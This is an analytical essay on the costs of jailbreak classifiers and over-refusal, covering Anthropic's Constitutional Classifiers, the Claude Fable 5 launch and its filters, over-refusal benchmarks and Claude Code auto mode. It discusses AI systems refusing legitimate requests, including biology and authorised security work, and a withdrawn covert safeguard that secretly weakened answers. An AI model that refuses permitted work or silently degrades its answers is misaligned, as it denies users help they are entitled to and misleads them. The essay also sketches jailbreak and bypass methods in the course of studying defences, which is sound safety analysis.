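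## How much wrongful blocking jailbreak classifiers cost

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published measurements of misses and wrongful blocks for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse such requests, so the classifiers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks that get past this training.

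### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) turned these rules into training data by having a language model without safety training write requests and answers for each category of harmful and harmless content. They made more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks. They then added harmless text from contractors and trained smaller language models to tell harmful text from harmless text. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

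Including harmless categories, such as school chemistry, cooking and common medicines, alongside the forbidden ones improved resistance to jailbreaks by over 40%. The classifiers were allowed to block only a limited number of harmless requests, and a classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry can probably use a stricter threshold without exceeding that limit.

The first version used two classifiers. One checked the user's input, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it and cut it off if the score passed the decision threshold. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, harmful information got out before the cut-off in 1.17% of cases.

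Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful blocks. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, for instance, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful blocks by at most 0.5 percentage points. Like a threshold, such a limit implies a judgement about how much worse it is to miss a jailbreak than to block a harmless request, even if the developer never quantifies it.

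### The first version

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 actively took part. Participants received ten forbidden CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a field. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

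The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a person without expertise would need reliable help at many stages of making a weapon. They used a simple model in which each stage succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful red-teamer, they assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers would get a full answer 60% of the time and a half-detailed one otherwise, which gives a 77% chance of success per stage. The chance of completing ten stages is then about 7%, compared with about 60% if every answer were fully detailed. The researchers present the model only as an illustration because it treats the stages as independent and allows no second tries.

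The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The researchers had set its thresholds for robustness, and a filter that blocked everything would have done even better in the same contest. Customers refused nearly half the time would switch to another model.

The researchers then expanded the harmless categories, recalibrated the thresholds and varied the training data more. Under the prototype's CBRN rules, the improved method wrongly blocked about 1.74% of production traffic. The best-known results come from another version that covered only chemical weapons. That version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 machine-generated prompts. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

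A rise of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the rise as not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly produce a gap that large even if the classifiers had no effect. For example, if a model without classifiers refuses 1% of conversations, two samples of 5,000 can differ by 0.4 points by chance.

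The classifiers may still have blocked some people. They can add refusals but can't remove any, so if both versions handled the same conversations and gave the same replies, the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals. The sample was too small to measure the rise precisely, and a count of 19 is compatible with a true rise of about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points, or 2,300 to 5,900 extra refusals per million conversations.

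The low refusal rate and the 3,000-plus hours of red-teaming therefore come from different systems. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demo of classifiers for chemical weapons. In it, 339 people with some success at jailbreaking attacked the system for a total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier in the demo than they would be in practice, because an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

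### The 2026 successor

In later tests, attackers got past the first design by scattering a request across harmless-looking text or by having the model disguise its answer. The request and the answer can each look innocent in such cases when judged alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request, and dropped the separate output check. Red-teamers then found less than half as many high-risk attacks per attempt (those that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions). But the new design needed 50% more computing than the old one.

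To reduce this, the researchers used a lightweight classifier to check all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage then uses a little computing but doesn't affect the user. In the final system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic, or 55,000 exchanges per million, and the whole system refused 500 per million. Blocking all the escalated exchanges would have caused 110 times as many refusals.

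The final system's first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that calculates a harmfulness score from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its scores over neighbouring pieces of text so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of these two were more independent than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining them caught more attacks.

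| Design | Refusals per million requests | High-risk attacks found | Computing (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 730 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 380 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 150 |
| Two stages | 360 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 500 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 3.5 |

The last row describes the final system, which the researchers ran in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. It used about 1/40 as much computing as the exchange classifier and about 1/28 as much as the earlier design. In about 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak.

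Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over what the model already refused, while the 0.05% includes everything the classifiers flagged, even requests that the model would have refused anyway and any that were really harmful. The 0.05% is therefore an upper limit on the classifiers' wrongful blocks in that traffic. The first version of the classifiers also covered only chemical weapons, while the second covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

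The rebuilt earlier design is a better comparison. It refused 730 requests per million, and the final system refused about a third fewer, though even this comparison involves different Claude models and different periods. The final system refused 140 more requests per million than the two-stage design without a probe, but used about an eighth as much computing.

The evidence that it is more robust is weaker than the table suggests. Even if all attempts were independent, a system as vulnerable as the earlier design would have at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The evidence for judging whole exchanges is somewhat stronger, since the three newer designs together had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks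 for the two-stage design that lacks a probe.

Even on this cautious reading, the newer designs refused fewer requests than the earlier one and were probably harder to break. A better classifier can do both at once, which moving a threshold can't. A rate of wrongful blocks that was reasonable in early 2025 may therefore be hard to defend once a better technique is available, especially under ALARP, where a developer needs a good reason to decline a cheap improvement. Whoever accepts a failure rate should revisit it when the technique improves. A developer can also use the improvement to block more topics rather than to refuse fewer requests, and Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 with broad blocking, which it then narrowed.

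### Whether safer models refuse more

Over-refusal benchmarks test models on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. Their results have often suggested that safer models wrongly refuse more often. XSTest, from 2023, had 250 handwritten prompts, and by 2024 the best models could answer nearly all of them.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *OR-Bench*. They had a model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones, then kept the 80,000 rewritten prompts that at least two of three other models judged safe. They tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest of these and on 600 harmful requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings).

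Newer models generally refused less. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard harmless prompts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 44%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 57% to 13% over three releases, but the last release refused only 62% of the harmful requests. The rates for harmless prompts are far higher than ordinary users would experience, because the researchers chose the hard prompts from those that several leading models had already refused.

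In another experiment, Cui and colleagues instructed models to be safe as well as helpful. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused about 35% more of the harmful requests and 55% more of the harmless ones. The tradeoff was much better for Mistral Large, which refused about 20% more of the harmful requests but only 10% more of the harmless ones.

Later studies differ on whether safer models refuse more harmless prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation between unsafe compliance and over-refusal across 72 models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found almost none across 21 models tested on OR-Bench. One of those models refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied with 12% of harmful ones. But *SSP-Bench* (September 2026) again found a strong correlation of 0.84 between safety and over-refusal.

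The results depend partly on which models and prompts researchers choose. Comparisons across developers reflect differences in both caution and technique. If the models differ mainly in caution, the safer ones will refuse more harmless requests, but if some developers have better techniques, their models can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. The study of robotic health attendants supports this explanation. Within families of models that rarely complied with harmful instructions, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless ones, but this pattern did not appear across all 72 models.

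A high refusal rate alone is poor evidence of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) compared models on biological research prompts using Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of legitimate requests refused. Grok 4.20 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often. Kimi K2.6 refused the most but scored close to zero because it refused legitimate requests nearly as often as harmful ones.

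### Limited answers instead of refusals

Cui and colleagues call refusal a "false binary", because a model can often give a useful answer without the dangerous part. OpenAI built this idea into GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. They worded a request for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material in two ways, and an earlier model, o3, answered one version in full and refused the other.

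A *safe completion* is an answer that helps as far as the safety policy allows, for example with general guidance but no operational detail. During training, OpenAI scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, h, and for safety, s, and rewarded the model with

reward = h × s.

A detailed but clearly dangerous answer scores 0 for safety and gets no reward. A safe but bare refusal gets little reward because it scores low for helpfulness. If a limited answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, it gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it to both. A refusal can also score well for helpfulness if it includes an explanation and suggests a safe alternative.

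To isolate the effect of this reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to give safe completions and the other to refuse. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. In a separate comparison on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal version's in 30%.

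Safe completions can reduce the harm from both kinds of error, because a legitimate user gets something useful and a missed harmful request may reveal less. On prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. The models also differ in many other ways, so safe completions may not explain the whole difference.

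The gain for legitimate users is less clear. In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, mostly because the model replaced bare refusals with warnings and alternatives. It rose only slightly for harmless and ambiguous prompts, where wrongful blocks occur. The averages also cover only answers that the graders considered safe. A chemist who needs an exact quantity may find a general overview as useless as a refusal, but a count of refusals would not include that failure. To detect such failures, developers have to measure whether users got what they needed.

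*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This can make a wrongful refusal less frustrating, though the user still doesn't get the answer.

### What an average refusal rate hides

A classifier with a low average rate of wrongful blocking can still block a small group of users often. Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, almost doubling the total. That increase is about nine times the 0.38-percentage-point increase they measured on general traffic.

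The classifiers did worse on more specialised questions. They wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Exam questions aren't typical of what chemists ask, but the gap suggests that the classifiers had trouble telling advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so better technique can lower this rate too. The successor's probe may not help, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

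Even if the average refusal rate is 0.05%, specialists could face a much higher one. If all the refusals fell on a group that sent 1% of requests, 5% of that group's requests would be refused. For a group that sent 0.1%, the rate would be 50%. A random sample of 5,000 conversations would include only about 50 from the larger group and five from the smaller one, so developers need separate samples of the users whose work most resembles what the classifier blocks.

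Production traffic also leaves out people who have stopped using the service. Suppose a service handles a million requests, including 10,000 from chemists, and refuses 500 of the chemists' requests and nobody else's. If half the chemists switch to another model, the service will refuse only about 250 requests, and its overall refusal rate will fall from 0.05% to about 0.025%, even though it still refuses 5% of the remaining chemists' requests.

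## Claude Fable 5's broad blocking and its later narrowing

The classifiers Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 refused about 500 requests per million. Six months later, the company released a far more capable model, Claude Fable 5, with filters that interrupted up to one session in 20. Anthropic knew many of those interruptions would be mistaken and spent the summer reducing them. In the meantime, a US government order led it to take the model offline for 19 days over a single reported bypass.

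### A wide margin instead of a delay

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. In April the company had withheld a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

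For the general release, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request in the Claude apps, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user got a notice. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch.

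Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with "almost all biology queries blocked". Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because of concern about well-resourced attackers and partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Legitimate and dangerous work also overlap in biology. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

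Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes the residual risk that the company accepted. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It rated the catastrophic risk from such weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. Filters can't remove all of that risk, because a state that stole the model's weights could run it without them.

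Anthropic accepted so many wrongful blocks because a more precise biology classifier needed further research, and waiting for it would have delayed the whole model by "weeks or months". Using the broad filter seems better than accepting that delay. Programmers got Fable 5 at once, and biologists whose questions went to Opus 4.8 were no worse off than if Fable 5 had not come out. The estimate of the delay was realistic, since the improved biology classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after launch. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days, so the early release gave most users about 40 extra days with the model.

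This comparison leaves out attackers, who would have had no model to work on during a delay. It also justifies the broad filter only until the better one is available. Anthropic promised to narrow the filter as soon as it could, but set no date or rate of wrongful blocking that would require it to reconsider.

### What the fallback changes

The fallback made such a wide margin easier to justify. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless request outright. Under the threshold rule, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If an answer from Opus 4.8 spares the user nine-tenths of the loss from a refusal, C_block falls to a tenth of its former value and the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000. The developer can then justify blocking many more harmless requests.

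The weaker model has to serve legitimate users well enough without helping attackers much, which is hard when both ask about the same subject. By August, Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to a newer model, Opus 5. That probably made each wrongful block less harmful, whether or not the classifier had improved.

For developers who build Claude into their own software through its API, Anthropic blocked flagged requests outright unless the developer had set up a fallback. A single block can ruin an agent's work on a long task. In two benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench, Fable 5 scored zero on any task where its safeguards intervened, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

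### What users lost

At launch, Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes justified blocks, and it isn't comparable with the 500 per million for Sonnet 4.5 because a session can contain many requests. Like the averages for the earlier classifiers, it also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks fell, since Fable 5 answered hardly any biology questions.

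Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade to the weaker model. By the time the article came out, the same question received a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

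The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested the cyber filter on realistic, authorised hacking tasks with many steps. He told Information Age that Fable 5 handed every turn to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public*). This is good evidence that the filter held under sustained pressure, but because the work was authorised, every block also stopped a legitimate user.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned study on a site called seconds0, tried to measure wrongful blocks more systematically. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

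| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The test was very small and captured the classifier at only one moment. Blocking 15 of 15 questions is compatible with a true block rate as low as 82%, and blocking none of 45 is compatible with a rate of about 6%. The overall 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would be blocked. Chance could also explain a result the study emphasizes, that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. If the true rates were equal, a gap of at least 15 to 11 in either direction would still occur about 10% of the time.

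The study describes the biology result as a misfire, but the result fits Anthropic's later admission that it had blocked almost all biology on purpose. The questions ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and, perhaps more surprisingly, the blocked ones returned an error instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. According to the study, one such error can halt a larger job in which several agents work together.

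### The hidden safeguard

Another safeguard affected far fewer people but caused more anger. Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using Fable 5 to build frontier language models, for example by designing chips or the systems that train models across many computers. It worried about speeding up developers who might not take comparable precautions, though it admitted it was unsure how serious this risk was.

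Willison (2026) and thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quoted the original passage from the system card. According to the passage, Anthropic would make Fable 5's own answers less effective instead of switching to another model. Its possible methods included rewriting the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model. The user would not be able to see any of these changes.

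Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is about 300 requests per million, fewer than the classifiers on Sonnet 4.5 had refused. But if the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would degrade about 30% of their requests.

Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters could be frustrating but that Anthropic was within its rights to use them. He considered the hidden safeguard damaging. Other critics worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably.

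Anthropic abandoned its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 the day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

A visible safeguard can need a wider margin because attackers can see which requests trigger the fallback and reword them until one gets through. To compensate, the developer may have to block more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less feedback, so it can be narrower and block fewer legitimate users. Anthropic's warning is consistent with this explanation.

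However, each wrongful intervention does more harm when it is hidden. A researcher who sees a fallback can rephrase the request or use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend days on a bad design or publish a misleading benchmark score. Secrecy also prevents the complaints that help a developer find its mistakes. The error on the protein question was discovered within a day because the user could see the downgrade. If Anthropic had wrongly weakened an answer about training infrastructure, the user might have blamed the model's ability, and outsiders would have found Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% very hard to check.

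The system card's changelog for 11 June records that Anthropic changed the safeguard. But the revised description omits the traffic estimate, so readers who want to know what the company originally accepted have to rely on the passages its critics copied.

### Nineteen days offline

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

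The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's stated aim was to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale, and it had never claimed that its filters were unbreakable. Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. One partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-turn cyber requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The launch announcement doesn't say how many requests the partner tried, so the result can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate.

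Anthropic argued that the Amazon bypass was minor. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work within the safety margin.

This argument from marginal risk is persuasive about the vulnerabilities in the report, but it is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have allowed, since the comparison covers only the examples that the Amazon researchers supplied. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and its access to the market depended on the result. It reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.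 Anthropic's account doesn't include the government's reasons for treating the bypass as grounds for export controls.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a miss. The Amazon researchers had clearly found some if a miss is any request that gets past a filter set to stop it. Under a narrower definition, which counts only requests that give an attacker a dangerous new ability, Anthropic had evidence that they had found none. The two definitions give different counts when a filter has a wide safety margin, because many of the requests it fails to stop are harmless.

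The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It added that the answers in the remaining cases might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not cover other techniques.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't give a rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* noted that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

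If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier is hard to justify by the harm it prevented. It blocked work that other models would do anyway, and it interrupted programmers more often. Under the marginal rule from the two-filter example, a developer should reject such a change. The calculation changes if the classifier helped end the suspension, because taking the model offline had blocked every legitimate user. The developer then has to consider how a regulator will respond to a miss, as well as the damage an attacker could do with it.

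### Which misses demand action

After the return, Anthropic published a more detailed account of what its cyber classifiers should stop. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
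| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, incident response, analysing malware | Allow |

The categories make it possible to judge how bad a miss is. Helping with ransomware is a serious failure, while helping to scan a public website may need no response. The categories also show where practice differs from intention. Incident response and malware analysis count as benign, but Hugging Face said leading commercial models refused this work during its emergency in July.

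Anthropic also published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
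- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential gets zero.

The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scale is roughly logarithmic. Adding the scores therefore resembles multiplying the underlying quantities, which makes sense because a powerful technique does more expected harm if attackers can easily find and reuse it.

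A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when it became public, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would add no capability and its rating would drop to CJS-0.

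Assessors can raise the provisional level if, for instance, no quick fix exists or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, but they can't lower it. This protects the rating from a manager who wants to avoid an expensive response. Pressure can still affect the four scores, especially capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment.

The choice of baseline has a similar weakness. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing that other models couldn't, which would make it CJS-0. So the scale Anthropic drafted supports its own side of the argument with the government. That is a reason to have someone else do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Because the baseline includes widely available models, a jailbreak's rating also falls whenever a competitor releases a model with the same ability, even if attackers as a whole have become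 more dangerous.

The scale is an incomplete rule for when to reopen a decision. Anthropic committed to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and it set up a team to monitor reports around the clock, but it set no deadlines for the lower levels. The scale also doesn't account for the harm a fix causes. A medium jailbreak might justify a fix that interrupts one coding session in 10,000 but not one that interrupts one in 50, and a developer can't determine the acceptable rate of interruptions from the rating alone.

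### Fewer blocks, unknown misses

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

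Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it said that all biology-related fallbacks across its products had fallen by 85%, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) likewise reported an 85% cut in biology blocks. In September Anthropic said that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September description does not cover professional research, where a high rate of blocking could continue unnoticed.

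Neither announcement gives the miss rate before or after the change. Anthropic said only that it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without the miss rates, readers can't tell whether the company built a better classifier or accepted more risk. Anthropic's illustration suggests some of both. It shows the boundary moving to allow more requests, which Anthropic attributes to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones.

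Suppose the old filter diverted 100,000 biology requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and the new one diverts 15,000. If the new filter still catches 9 of the 10, users gain about 85,000 answers from the stronger model for one additional miss. If it catches only 5, they gain about 17,000 for each additional miss. In either case, someone could reasonably say that the filter still generally triggers on harmful requests. But when a miss might contribute to a biological weapon, the difference between catching 9 and catching 5 could decide whether the change was justified.

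The next revision came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic announced 60% fewer false positives from its cyber safeguards. More precisely, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. In July it had still intended to block the search for vulnerabilities that other models couldn't find. Anthropic's reason for the new policy was that finding vulnerabilities helps defenders fix them. Some of the 60% therefore comes from the change in policy, and Anthropic did not publish how much came from greater accuracy. Requests for penetration testing, writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities still went to the Opus models.

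Anthropic also counts false positives more narrowly than users would. In its August post, a false positive is a block on content that the filter isn't supposed to cover. A request from a penetration tester with a client's written permission is legitimate but falls within the filter's scope, so blocking it counts as a success, and Anthropic could reduce its false positives to zero while still blocking every such request.

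Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores roughly measures how much the remaining blocks reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. This gap suggests that the filters still noticeably affected some coding tasks after the revision, though part of it could be chance, and benchmark tasks don't represent ordinary work.

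Anthropic commissioned two organisations to test the new cyber safeguards and used automated attacks from the security company Gray Swan. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If "critical" has the same meaning as in the draft scale, the testers may still have found jailbreaks of high or medium severity. The finding also doesn't include a rate to compare with the one before Anthropic loosened the filters.

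### Verified access

Narrower filters can't help a professional whose legitimate request is identical to an attacker's. Anthropic has tried to learn more about who is asking in these cases. In the threshold rule, vetting lowers p, the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that one in 100 requests from the general public for help breaking into a network is harmful, but only one in 100,000 from vetted security firms. A threshold of one in 10,000 would block the public's requests and allow the firms'.

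By September Anthropic had two verification programmes. The Cyber Verification Program offered some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cyber safeguards for defensive work, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gave its first participants access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. Other safeguards stayed in place, so a biologist did not gain access to the model's hacking abilities. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations.

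Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes one model, again offered in two forms, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by then. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and life scientists can apply through their own programme.

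Vetting can also fail, because an attacker may steal a trusted account or work for a trusted organisation, and then face weaker filters than the public does. Monitoring is one protection against this. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, which also helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. Some customers can't accept this retention, so Anthropic has been developing a system that keeps the data on the customer's infrastructure and runs automated checks there.

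The programmes also do little for people who can't apply or can't wait. A student or independent researcher may have no organisation to vouch for them. A company that discovers an intruder at midnight needs help that night, but it will meet the same filters as everyone else unless it already has verified access.

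## Claude Code's auto mode and the replacement of human approval

Fable 5's filters judge users' requests, but a coding agent's actions also need checking, because it can cause damage while carrying out a harmless request. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on the user's machine, and at first it asked for permission before nearly every change. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a classifier, rather than the user, approves or blocks actions. In August the company made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic knew that the classifier missed some dangerous actions, but argued that users clicking through permission prompts missed far more.

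### Approval by habit

A permission prompt protects only the users who read it. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People can read every prompt carefully and still approve almost all of them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests, though people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. The stronger evidence is that many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

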